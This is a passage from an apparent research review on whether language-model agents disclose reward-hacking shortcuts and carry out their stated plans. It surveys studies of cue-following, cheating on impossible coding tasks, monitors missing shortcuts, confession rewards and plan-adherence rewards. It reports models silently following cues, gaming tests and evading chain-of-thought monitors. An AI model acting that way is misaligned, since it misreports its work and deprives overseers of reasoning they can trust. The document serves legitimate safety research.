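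The starting model's habits matter at least as much as the reward. The loan researchers measured how often the untrained model used each attribute in its reasoning, and whether it made the rewarded decision when it did. Training made the model mention an attribute more often if the two tended to go together, and less often if they tended not to. The changes were small, and the researchers describe their method of detecting mentions as uncertain. In their view, the model never learned to mention nationality because it wrote no sentences about it for training to reinforce.

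Training a model to behave well first doesn't guarantee that it will be open about its shortcuts. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, models that had first learned to follow a constitution, a written statement of the values they should have, still learned to cheat when rewarded for it. On a second set of impossible coding tasks, Impossible-SWEbench, all three monitors caught fewer of these models' shortcuts than of gpt-oss-20b's. The paper suggests that the constitution-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. Adding constitution questions to about a quarter of each training step did not reduce the cheating.

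### Teaching a model to name the cue

If disclosure depends on the starting model, developers can train that model to disclose before outcome-based training begins. Turpin and colleagues did this with a method they call verbalization fine-tuning. They gave the model questions with two kinds of cue, a black square and a statement that the model had first suggested a particular option. When the model followed a cue without mentioning it, they took its reasoning for the same question without the cue. A stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then edited that reasoning as little as possible so that it acknowledged the cue and ended with the cued answer. When the model resisted the cue, they used the uncued reasoning unedited. They fine-tuned the model on these texts, then trained it with the flawed reward.

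For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy with bias-augmented consistency training, which teaches a model to answer as if the cue weren't there. The table gives averages over the five kinds of cue that neither method used in fine-tuning. The last column gives accuracy on questions without cues.

| Preparation | Discloses the cue, before and after the flawed reward | Undisclosed shortcuts after it, as a share of all answers | Accuracy after it |
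|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 88% | 65% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 99% | 60% |
| Trained to name cues | 43% → 94% | 6% | 63% |

Training the model to ignore cues cut their influence from 10% to 2.5%, so before training with the flawed reward, this copy had the fewest undisclosed shortcuts of the three. The reward then taught it to follow the cues anyway, and by then it almost never mentioned them. Disclosure fell to zero for three of the cues, so a developer reading its reasoning would not have found even one example of the model using them to prompt a search for others.

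Equal rewards alone would not favour naming the cue, so they do not explain the rise from 43% to 94% in the copy trained to name cues. The rise probably comes from how the model took the shortcut early on. In 1,000 attempts, this copy would at first follow the cue about 100 times and name it in about 43 of those. If naming the cue always leads to the cued answer, as it did in the fine-tuning examples, those 43 attempts all earn the reward, while the other 957 earn it only about 57 times, or 6% of the time. Training favours text that tends to come before success, so it makes naming the cue much more common.

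Naming the cue would earn the unprepared model just as much reward, but the model names it in only about 8 of every 1,000 attempts. Silent shortcuts are more than ten times as common, so training reinforces them far more often, and the model learns to follow the cue without mentioning it. Once silent attempts always succeed, naming the cue no longer has an advantage. Turpin and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that already names cues more easily learns the shortcut by reasoning about it. They did not test whether early frequencies explain this, but that explanation matches the pattern in the loan experiment.

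The method makes shortcuts visible but not rarer, since all three copies followed the cues more than 99% of the time by the end. Turpin and colleagues report no loss of performance compared with outcome-based training alone, but the prepared copy was 2 points less accurate on questions without cues (63% against 65%), and all three copies were far below the original model's 73%. The evidence comes from one small model and single-step shortcuts. However, Turpin and colleagues did find that disclosure stayed high for cues they left out of the flawed reward, so it is not limited to the cues that were rewarded.

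A model could also score well on disclosure by blaming a cue in every answer, including answers the cue had not affected. Its reasoning would then be no more informative than if it never mentioned the cue, so Turpin and colleagues measure false admissions separately. For an agent, the fine-tuning examples would have to cover the kinds of shortcut it might discover in its own work. If the training worked, the agent in the invoice example would name the file of expected totals in its plan, as agent C did, and a reviewer could stop it before it edited anything.

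### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI has tried rewarding disclosure. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confession after their main answer, with an honesty reward that doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, reports that confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

Agent C faced a conflict because announcing the shortcut lowered its reward. Rewarding the confession separately removes that conflict, since an agent can take the shortcut, keep whatever reward the tests give, and earn more by admitting what it did. This does not discourage the shortcut, so developers still have to act on the confessions by repairing the faulty task or rejecting the work.

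The honesty reward depends on the grader's ability to tell true confessions from false ones. If an agent altered a test, the grader can check its confession against the log. The loan model's confessions would be much harder to grade. A confession that mentioned income and expenses but not nationality would match the model's reasoning and recommendation, and nothing in a single application would contradict it. If the grader accepted such confessions, training would reward the omission.

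A related method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, trains models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, where errors are easy to verify. According to *Split Personality Training*, the models then also admitted to hidden goals when researchers questioned them adversarially. This suggests that training models to admit one kind of fault can lead them to admit others that a grader could not check directly.

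Both methods train the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, which could reduce its performance or force a choice between capability and honesty. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays inactive while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main model's behaviour, so it also can't make the main model's plan more open. If agent B had such a reporter, it would still tell its reviewer that it meant to trace the cause, and only the report written afterwards could reveal that it had copied the expected totals.

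## How far agents carry out the plans they state

An agent that states its shortcuts still misleads its reader if it then does something else. Two large studies from 2026 measured how often agents depart from plans, one using plans the agents wrote themselves and the other using plans people gave them. Both found a wide gap between plan and action, but neither was designed to test whether outcome rewards cause it, so the evidence on that point is indirect.

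### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota and colleagues had three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) write a plan for each task and then carry it out. The tasks came from ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in a text-based world; Mind2Web and WebArena, two collections of website tasks; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The models took one action at a time in the usual agent loop, called ReAct. The plan stayed in the model's text, but the program did not force the model to follow it.

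A rule-based program then compared each plan with the log. A run kept the plan's structure only if the program could match every checkable step to an action, in the planned order. Extra actions didn't disqualify a run. For example, if the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine, the agent could visit a second countertop to find the mug. The table gives the share of runs that kept the structure, as a range across the three models.

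| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench falls below that range. The WebArena row is the least certain, because the paper's text gives higher rates and shorter plans than its table.

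Agents would carry out fewer of their longer plans even if they were equally reliable at every step, because each step is another chance to deviate. An agent that followed each step with probability 0.9 would carry out 73% of three-step plans but only 43% of eight-step plans. The measured fall is often steeper. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 carried out 73% of its shortest plans and 10% of those with eight to ten steps. Longer plans also tend to go with harder tasks, and some agents may have run out of actions because every run was limited to 24.

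The measure is also noisy. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program's agreement with each person was similarly low, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The fall with length is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

Some departures from the plans may have been sensible revisions. Before writing a plan, the model chose one of four types, including "sequential", which lets the agent change the remaining steps after each result, and "predefined", which does not. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 kept 30% of its predefined plans and 23% of its sequential ones, while Qwen kept 28% and 21%. If permitted revisions explained most of the departures, the models would have kept far more of their predefined plans.

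### Making the program enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues then replaced the general loop with four programs, one for each type of plan. The predefined program works through a fixed list of steps. The sequential program carries out one step and then lets the model rewrite the rest. The hierarchical program splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. The search program has the model write up to four plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a model pick the best run. The table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates.

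| Arrangement | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| General loop, no plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| General loop, plan in the text | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Predefined program | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Sequential program | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchical program | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search program | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The abstract reports that DeepSeek-V4's success rate nearly doubled on ALFWorld, from 0.48 to 0.92, and rose by 8 points on SWE-bench. Both gains compare the general loop with whichever program did best on that benchmark. Picking the best program after seeing the scores slightly inflates its score, but the other two models also improved on ALFWorld, Qwen from 0.54 to 0.80 and Gemma from 0.15 to 0.60. The models could not reliably pick the best program themselves. Shuffling each model's choices at random across tasks left its success rate about the same.

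The search program gets several tries per task, about 3.3 on average in DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld runs. To check whether this explained its lead, the researchers ran the plain loop three times on each task and had the same judge choose among the runs. Success on ALFWorld reached only 0.53, and a judge that always picked a successful run when there was one would have reached 0.60. Extra tries account for only part of the lead on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench, three plain runs and a judge scored 0.41, slightly above the search program.

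Holding agents to their plans usually improved their success only a little, so abandoning plans may not be the main reason they fail. The closest test is the predefined program, which holds the model to its original steps and adds little else. It raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate by 8 points on ALFWorld and 1 point on SWE-bench, and Qwen's by 1 point on ALFWorld. Only Gemma, which had done very badly in the general loop, gained a lot.

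An agent can also leave an enforced plan unfinished. The hierarchical program had the best success rate on SWE-bench, but in the one set of runs with completion data, DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 2 of the roughly 14 units in its plans and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. The program enforces the order of the steps, but the agent can still run out of actions. The benefit probably comes mostly from how the program divides the work, and less from a closer match between the agent's stated plan and its actions.

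Poor plans don't seem to be the main problem either. A model that saw only the task, the available tools and the plan rated DeepSeek-V4's plans for the general loop at 2.84 out of 3, as high as for any of the four programs. Across tasks, the correlation between these ratings and success was at most 0.18, so a reviewer learns little about whether an agent will succeed from how sound its plan looks.

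### Plans that people give to agents

The other study is Liu and colleagues' analysis of 21,120 bug-fixing runs by GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The models received a four-phase repair plan (find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it, validate the patch) or a variation on it, rather than writing their own.

The compliance score is the geometric mean of three fractions: the share of planned phases that occurred, the share that occurred in the right order, and the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run combined. One run that completed every planned phase but reproduced the bug before reading the code gets 1, ¾ and 1, for a score of 0.91. A run that read the code, patched it and submitted without any tests skipped half the plan but still scores 0.63, from fractions of ½, ½ and 1.

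This measure is coarser but much more reliable than the one for self-written plans. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). However, the score doesn't measure quality, so any new test the agent writes before patching counts as reproducing the bug.

Given the standard plan, Devstral-small went through the phases in order but often added extra ones, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases, but it skipped some or took them out of order. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, its failed runs, if anything, followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely of the four models.

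The researchers then changed the plan to see what the agents would do.

- **No plan.** All four models fixed fewer bugs. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which went through most of the phases anyway, lost little. The two DeepSeek models lost more, although they had followed the plan less closely.
- **A plan with a phase missing.** Without the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed notably fewer bugs. They also reproduced the bug less often than they did with no plan at all. Overall, an incomplete plan did more harm than none.
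- **A plan in a different order.** The plan now put the patch before the reproduction. Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first regardless. DeepSeek-V3 often did patch first, and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191. That gain disappeared when the researchers counted only bugs on which the model's results had been the same in three runs of the standard plan.
- **A plan with reminders.** The scaffold repeated the standard plan every five steps, and all four models fixed more bugs.

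Removing the plan changed what the DeepSeek models did and how well they did it, so the plan affected their behavior even though their adherence to it was low. Devstral-small, by contrast, mostly went through the phases with or without the plan. Leaving one phase out of the plan made these models do that phase less, which shows that text can steer even a model with strong default behavior.

The effect of the reminders is harder to interpret because compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, while the other three models fixed more bugs with about the same compliance. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept the agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. An agent can do this without missing a phase, so the compliance score would not reflect it.

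### Mismatches within a single step

Agents can drift from a plan over dozens of steps, but the mismatches described earlier in phone agents occur within a single step. Dong and colleagues divide these mismatches into execution gaps, where the reasoning points to the right action but the agent takes a wrong one, and reasoning gaps, where the agent takes the right action after reasoning that points to a different one.

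Their data include one comparison of the same model under different training. One version of UI-TARS-7B was trained by supervised fine-tuning, and another had further preference training, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely. The supervised version already had a gap of one kind or the other in 12% to 17% of steps, depending on the test set, and the combined rate was 0.4 to 1.9 points higher in the preference-trained version. Dong and colleagues write that preference training slightly improved alignment at each size, but their detailed results for this model show slightly worse alignment.

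These differences are too small to rely on. The researchers used another phone agent to infer which action each piece of reasoning implied, and it matched human judgement in only 77% to 94% of cases. Some of the gaps they counted are also trivial. In one, an agent looking for podcasts in a news app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, but it correctly pressed the phone's own back key instead.

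The mismatches existed before preference training began, and preference training isn't outcome-based reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues blame supervised fine-tuning for many of the reasoning gaps. They think a model that imitates recorded actions learns to go straight from the screen to the action, ignoring what it has just written.

Other evidence suggests that text written immediately before an action usually does control it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that had to move log files and leave locked ones alone, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file started out locked. Two Qwen models never moved the locked file when they acted on their own reasoning. When each was given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. They had moved the file in 45 and 41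 pairs when it was unlocked, so swapping the reasoning had nearly the same effect as unlocking the file.

A reader could not easily have used this influence. When the researchers edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, which were the ones that mattered to a reviewer, the move changed in just one pair. The action depended on the reasoning as a whole, so a reviewer who changes one line of a plan may not change the agent's behaviour either.

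### Rival explanations

Four explanations for the gap could hold even if outcome rewards played no part in it. The plan may influence the agent less as the text grows, the agent may be unable to do what it planned, it may have good reason to depart from the plan, or it may be following habits learned from examples.

There is fairly good evidence that plans lose influence over an agent's actions as a task goes on. Reminders helped every model without any change to its training. Reasoning also strongly affected the very next action in the log-file experiment, while agents rarely carried out long plans to the end in the longer tasks. But nobody has varied the distance between the same plan and the same action, so the difficulty of long tasks could explain some of this.

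Agents fail to carry out some plans because they are unable to. In one ALFWorld run from Oota and colleagues, the plan was to find a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the garbage can. The agent found the tomato by its fourth action, then spent the next sixteen actions opening, closing, using and examining the microwave, and never reached the garbage can. It apparently could not work out the right command, and nothing suggests that it had dropped the plan. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on 31 harder bugs from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where plan compliance fell by 13% on average. The DeepSeek models kept returning to reading and patching, and often never reached validation.

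GPT-5 mini was probably revising its plans sensibly on easy bugs, since there is little to reproduce when the bug report already gives the location. Sensible revision explains less of the failure to keep to predefined plans, although neither study checked whether each departure was justified.

Devstral-small reproduced bugs first out of habit, even when told not to. Outcome-based training could have taught it that habit, because a patch is more likely to pass if the agent has seen the bug happen. But Liu and colleagues describe Devstral-small as a distilled model, meaning one trained on a larger model's outputs, so it could also have learned the habit by imitation. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example texts, often skipped phases too.

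DeepSeek-R1, a close relative of V3 trained with far more reinforcement learning, had the lowest compliance of the four models. This seems to be the strongest evidence against outcome rewards, but R1 often failed in a way that has little to do with planning. It wrote its commands as plain text instead of in the format the scaffold required, and the scaffold ended the run after repeated errors. This happened on 349 of 497 bugs with the plan that left out reproduction, and on 413 with a plan that added a closing summary. A run that ends early skips the later phases whether or not the agent meant to follow them. Liu and colleagues speculate that R1's failures come from training that optimises for short-term reward, but they did not test this.

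Separating the runs that fixed the bug from those that failed removes some of this confusion, because a successful run got at least as far as producing a working patch. The table gives average compliance scores for the six settings that have them.

| Plan given | V3, bug fixed | R1, bug fixed | V3, not fixed | R1, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction phase | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
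| No validation phase | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Added runs of existing tests | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Added summary | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Patch before reproduction | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Standard plan with reminders | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Among failed runs, R1 scores between 0.13 and 0.41 below V3. Among successful runs the difference is only 0.01 to 0.14, and in two settings it is close to zero. Most of R1's apparent failure to follow plans therefore comes from failed runs, many of which probably failed because of the formatting errors. The remaining difference is also hard to attribute to reinforcement learning. R1 fixed fewer bugs, and these were probably the easier ones, where skipping a phase does the least harm. The two models also differ in other ways.

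Outcome rewards may still contribute to the gap. The equal-reward argument gives no reason to expect training to close a gap that already exists, and the question-answering experiments show written reasoning losing its influence on some tasks. But similar gaps also appear in models that learned mostly by imitation, and changing the scaffold alone improved results substantially. Present evidence doesn't show whether outcome-based training widens the gap in agents, narrows it by making them more competent, or has no effect on it.

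### The experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have measured how closely the same agent follows its stated plans before and after outcome-based training. The PACT experiments came close but lack a consistency score for the starting model. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, is perhaps the nearest. Reinforcement learning modestly increased the agreement between its models' stated reasons and the correct labels. The reasons therefore became more accurate, but this doesn't show whether the models acted on them.

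A direct test would start from one agent that has had supervised fine-tuning but no outcome-based training. Researchers would train copies of it on bug-fixing tasks with a pass or fail reward, saving a version at regular intervals. Other copies would receive the same tasks and a similar amount of further supervised training, so that any change due to practice alone would show up in both groups. Each kind of training would need several runs, because reinforcement learning is partly random. *Why2Speak* warns that comparing rewards from single runs can mislead.

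The saved versions would then write plans for new bugs and carry them out in the same scaffold. Training could change the plans, the actions or both, and adherence alone wouldn't show which, so the researchers could also have each version carry out the other versions' plans. If the trained agent follows the starting agent's plans less closely than the starting agent did, training has weakened the link from plan to action. If it follows them just as closely but its own plans have become vaguer, training has changed what it writes. Exchanging plans holds the plan fixed and measures P(action | task, plan) on its own. Counting the checkable steps in each plan would also keep vague plans, like agent D's, from being scored as closely followed.

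The rival explanations need controls as well:

- To allow for honest revision, the agent gets a command for updating its plan, and the researchers score each action against the latest version.
- To measure loss of influence over long texts, they repeat some runs with reminders.
- To keep breakdowns out of the score, they report runs that end in malformed commands or at the step limit separately.
- To test causal use, they replace the plan with a different workable one and rerun the task.
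- To test disclosure, they leave a shortcut in some tasks, such as the file of expected totals in the invoice example, and check whether the plan mentions it when the agent uses it.

The experiment would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version to detect a fall in adherence from 25% to 20% by the usual statistical standards. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 bugs, so each version would need more than two passes through it, and repeated runs on the same bug aren't independent.

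If outcome rewards weaken adherence, the copies trained on pass or fail should follow the exchanged plans less closely as training goes on, while the supervised copies hold steady. The fall should be largest on tasks with a shortcut, where an agent can earn reward by stating the intended method and doing something else. If agents depart from their plans mainly because they can't carry them out, adherence should rise in both groups as they get better at fixing bugs. If the plan has less influence as the text gets longer, all the versions should show a similar gap, and reminders of the plan should close much of it.

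## Rewards for carrying out the plan

Researchers compared feedback on steps with feedback on results before language-model agents were common. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school mathematics and found that both kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but feedback on steps led to fewer faulty steps in the solutions that reached the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one scoring model on human judgements of each step and another on whether the final answer was right, then had each pick the best of many attempts at competition problems. The model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often. In both studies, step feedback rewarded correct steps whether or not the solution had announced them beforehand, so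 a solution could name one method, use another correctly and still score well.

A plan-adherence reward gives an agent credit when its later actions match its plan. Several groups have built one since 2025, mostly to help agents complete more tasks rather than to produce plans that people could trust. The designers have to decide what to compare with the plan, who or what does the comparing, how much weight the match gets relative to the task result, and when the agent can earn the reward. Unlike the rewards for causal use described earlier, these rewards don't test what happens when the text changes.

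### Matching the plan with the reasoning

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, used a simple formula as the judge. They trained a search agent, PL-Search, to answer questions that take several lookups. The agent starts with a plan that lists sub-questions in order. For each one, it writes some reasoning, sends a search query, reads the three most relevant documents and summarises what it found. In the paper's example, the question is who built the ship used by the explorer who led the first crossing of Greenland's interior. The agent looks up who the leader was (Fridtjof Nansen), what his ship was called (the *Fram*) and who built it (Colin Archer).

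The plan reward depends on how many words each sub-question shares with the reasoning at the step of the same number:

overlap(p, t) = 2 × (words in common) / (words in p + words in t)

S = (1/K) × sum over k from 1 to K of overlap(p_k, t_k)

plan reward = 1 if S > 0.25, and S otherwise

Here K is the number of sub-questions, p_k is the k-th sub-question and t_k is the reasoning at the k-th step. In the example, the second sub-question is "Determine the name of the ship used by this team leader". The reasoning at that step has 14 words and repeats 8 of the sub-question's 11, so the overlap is 16/25, or 0.64. Over all three steps, S is about 0.7.

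The agent earns the full plan reward once S passes 0.25, and further repetition adds nothing. This cut-off is meant to prevent copying. When the researchers used S itself as the reward, the agent copied its sub-questions word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed around step 90, with the training score falling from 0.6 to 0.1. The agent can still copy with the cut-off in place, and the published example repeats most of its plan. Requiring a closer match lowered accuracy. On questions that need several lookups, the agent answered 37.0% correctly with the cut-off at 0.25, 36.5% at 0.5 and 35.2% at 0.75, compared with 35.3% with no plan reward.

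A cut-off of 0.25 is easy to reach in a short passage. A ten-word sub-question and twenty words of reasoning need to share only four words, which can include words like "the" and "of". If the reasoning runs to 70 words or more, a ten-word sub-question can't give an overlap above 0.25 even if the agent quotes it in full. The formula therefore favours short reasoning that restates the sub-question over a careful discussion of it. It also pairs texts by position, so if an agent adds an extra search in the middle, the later steps no longer line up with their sub-questions.

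The formula compares two pieces of the agent's text and does not include the search query. An agent could write that it needs to find out who built the *Fram*, search for something else, and still earn the plan reward. This may be rare in a search agent, because the reasoning comes immediately before the query, and the log-file experiments showed that text in that position can strongly affect the next action. The formula would be a much weaker check on the agent fixing the invoice bug. The sentence "Next I will write a test that reproduces the wrong total" overlaps well with the plan whether or not the agent then writes the test.

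### When the agent can earn it

PL-Search adds the plan reward to the outcome reward under one condition:

R = answer score + (0.1 × format reward + 0.1 × plan reward, only if the answer score is 0)

The answer score is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, so it is zero only when they share no words. The format reward checks that the agent wrote every required part and reasoned before each search. The researchers gave these extra rewards only when the answer score was zero, so that they would not disturb training on attempts that had already found all or part of the answer.

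The condition also means that a successful run loses no reward for ignoring its plan. Suppose one agent reaches the answer, Colin Archer, by following its three sub-questions, and another writes the same plan but correctly guesses the builder from memory. Both score 1. Among correct attempts, PL-Search is the same as ordinary outcome-based training, so the equal-reward argument still applies.

Among failed attempts, the plan reward can matter far more than its weight of 0.1 suggests. PL-Search uses GRPO with groups of five. Suppose all five attempts have the right format, one answers correctly, and two of the four failures earn the full plan reward while the other two earn none. The rewards are 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.98, the two failures that matched their plans get −0.35, and the other two get −0.64. Matching the plan reduces the penalty for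 failing, but training still discourages the failures that did so.

If the correct attempt had also failed and earned no plan reward, the five rewards would be 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The two attempts that matched their plans would get advantages of +1.22, and the other three would get −0.82. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so a difference of 0.1 produces advantages as large as a difference of 1 would, and a smaller weight on the plan reward would give the same result. With an outcome reward alone, the model would have learned nothing from this group. The plan reward therefore has the most influence on questions that the agent can't yet answer, where it trains the agent to keep its reasoning close to its plan while getting the answer wrong. Any effect on successful runs has to carry over through the shared weights.

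The condition can also reward a wrong answer more than a partly right one. A wrong answer with the right format and a matched plan earns 0.2, while a ten-word answer in which only "Archer" is right scores 2/12, or about 0.17, and gets nothing extra. Answers to these questions are usually short, so this probably matters little in practice.

### Judging actions

*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the agent's actions with the plan. It trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on text versions of household chores, questions about a simulated room, crafting recipes and the word game Wordle. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored each action against the current step of the plan, giving 2 points for full compliance, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none. This measures adherence much better than a word count does, because the agent earns nothing for announcing the step. It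 also takes more computation, since a large model has to read every action in every attempt.

The agent earned this reward in only the first of three stages:

1. **Following.** The reward was the sum of a format score, the adherence score and a score for the whole task, each rescaled to a common range. The task score was 2 for an efficient success, 1 for a success with wasted steps and 0 for a failure.
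2. **Planning.** A score for the quality of the plan replaced the adherence score.
3. **Both together.** Only the format and task scores remained.

Unlike the plan reward in PL-Search, the first-stage adherence score did not depend on whether the agent finished the task. If the three parts count equally, an agent that follows its plan perfectly and fails gets two-thirds of the maximum, the same as one that ignores its plan and succeeds without wasted steps. Such a strong incentive to follow the plan would be risky if the plans were bad or if the agent could choose them. In this stage DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the plans, by listing candidates and selecting the best one.

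The second stage still gave some reward for adherence. One of the three parts of the plan-quality score rates how easily the agent can carry out the plan, and DeepSeek-V3 judged this partly by whether the agent carried it out. By then the agent was writing its own plans, so it could raise this part of the score either by following the plan or by planning only what it would have done anyway.

The model rewrites the remaining steps of its plan after every action, which helps it succeed. On BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks in a small grid world, one trained model scored 68.24 when it updated its plan after every step and 53.28 when it updated every five steps. But, as with the replanning agents described earlier, an agent could fully follow each version of its plan and still end up far from the one a reviewer approved.

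### Keeping the plan out of the agent's reach

Cai and colleagues objected to a consistency reward because an agent that writes both the plan and the text or action compared with it can change either one to make them match. The phone agents in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* earn such a reward, although they produce the reasoning and the action in a single response. PL-Search has the same weakness because its agent writes both the sub-questions and the reasoning. PilotRL avoids it in its first stage by taking the plans from another model.

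*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) solved the problem by training in sequence. The system writes long research reports with citations. A planner first draws up a graph of search queries, branch reports that each combine the results of several searches, and a final answer that combines the branches. For each branch report, it lists two to six key points to cover. The planner sees the search results and can revise the graph once. An answerer then writes the branch reports and the final answer.

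The planner and the answerer are the same 8-billion-parameter model with two sets of small add-on weights. The researchers trained the planner first, then held its plans fixed while they trained the answerer. The planner's reward depended only on the plan, for example on whether its parts covered a list of topics a good answer should include and whether its search queries differed from one another. The planner therefore couldn't increase its reward by writing plans that were easy for the answerer to carry out, and the answerer couldn't increase its reward by changing the plan.

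Half of the answerer's reward came from carrying out the plan. For each branch report, a program computed two scores from the key points. One measured how close each key point was in meaning to a sentence of the report, using numerical representations of the two texts, and the other counted the share of the key point's words that appeared in the report. It averaged the two to get a score r for each branch, then combined the branches:

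execution reward = (number of branches) / (sum over branches of 1 / (1 + r)) − 1

If three branches score 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.6 and this formula gives 0.46, so the formula penalises a neglected branch more. But the agent still earns something for the other two branches. The researchers had tried using the lowest branch score, which would be 0 here, and found that it made training unstable.

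The other half of the reward was for the final answer. A language model judged it against the list of topics, and a program measured how many of the words in the branch reports reappeared in it. The second measure was meant to stop the answerer from writing good branch reports and then leaving them out of the final answer. Unlike PL-Search, DecomposeR rewards carrying out the plan on every attempt, whatever the quality of the final answer.

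A key point is a promise about content, so this reward covers only part of what a plan usually contains. The program runs every search in the graph automatically, so the answerer can't skip one. The reward also doesn't distinguish a full treatment of a key point from a mention of it. If the plan promises "kidney function in patients over 75", the sentence "No trial reported kidney function in patients over 75" matches every word of it. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the matching can give too much credit to similar but incomplete content. Responses also grew longer as the answerer trained. The researchers attribute this to pressure to cover the key points and point out that the reward has no term for length. But that also means it has no penalty for unnecessary text, and longer reports have more chances to match.

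### Training on success alone

*WebAnchor* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a similar aim but did not reward adherence to the plan. It trained web-search agents in two stages. In the first, a language model graded the agent's opening plan from 0 to 5 on six criteria, such as whether it covered every condition in the question and whether someone could carry it out as written. This stage trained the agent only on the words of its opening plan, so later mistakes did not count against the plan. In the second stage, which was meant to align the agent's actions with its plan, the agent carried out the whole task and earned a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise.

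The second stage doesn't compare the agent's actions with its plan. An agent that drops its plan after the first search and finds the answer earns the same reward of 1 as one that finds it by following the plan to the end. Training can still encourage adherence indirectly, because if the opening plans are good, attempts that follow them should succeed more often, and GRPO will then reinforce following them. This works only if departing from the plan is a worse way to find the answer, so the same training will favour a shortcut when one exists.

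The researchers supported their focus on the opening with an experiment on a 30-billion-parameter agent that had not yet received this training. They took questions that the agent answered correctly in only some attempts, fixed the first step to a correct or an incorrect one, and ran eight new attempts from each. Starting from an incorrect first step lowered accuracy by 24% to 31% on three benchmarks. In agents of this type, a step normally includes an action as well as reasoning, so some of the effect may come from what the first search returned rather than the text of the plan.

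On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, training the 30-billion-parameter agent on plan quality alone produced better plans than ordinary GRPO on all three reported measures, but lower accuracy (42.0% versus 44.0%). Adding the second stage raised accuracy to 46.0%, with plans of about the same quality. That is a 2-point gain over ordinary GRPO according to the paper's table, but the paper's text gives a lower baseline, which would make the gain 4 points.

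The second stage may have taught the agent to follow its good plans, but it may equally have taught the agent to search more persistently, since the average number of tool calls rose from 14.9 to 17.3. The paper reports a measure called alignment, but this appears to be a criterion for grading whether the plan keeps to the goal of the question, not whether the agent kept to the plan.

### What the researchers measured

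| System | Compared with the plan | When the agent earns it | Task score without it | Was adherence measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Search | Reasoning at each step | Only when the answer scores zero | 1.7–2.5 points lower | No, only answer accuracy |
| PilotRL | Each action | In the first of three stages | 1.4–3.8 points lower without that stage | Yes, during training, shown for one model |
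| DecomposeR | Text of each branch report | On every attempt | 5.7–10.1 points lower | Partly, as coverage of key points, with no figure given |
| WebAnchor | Nothing | Never | Not applicable | No, only plan quality and task success |

The figures in the fourth column come from different benchmarks, so they can't be compared across rows, but in each case the agents did better on their tasks with the reward than without it. For PL-Search, the range covers two versions of one 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over four sets of questions that need several lookups. For both versions, the largest drop without the reward came on the smallest set, which the researchers describe as noisy. Excluding that set, the average drops are 1.4 and 1.9 points.

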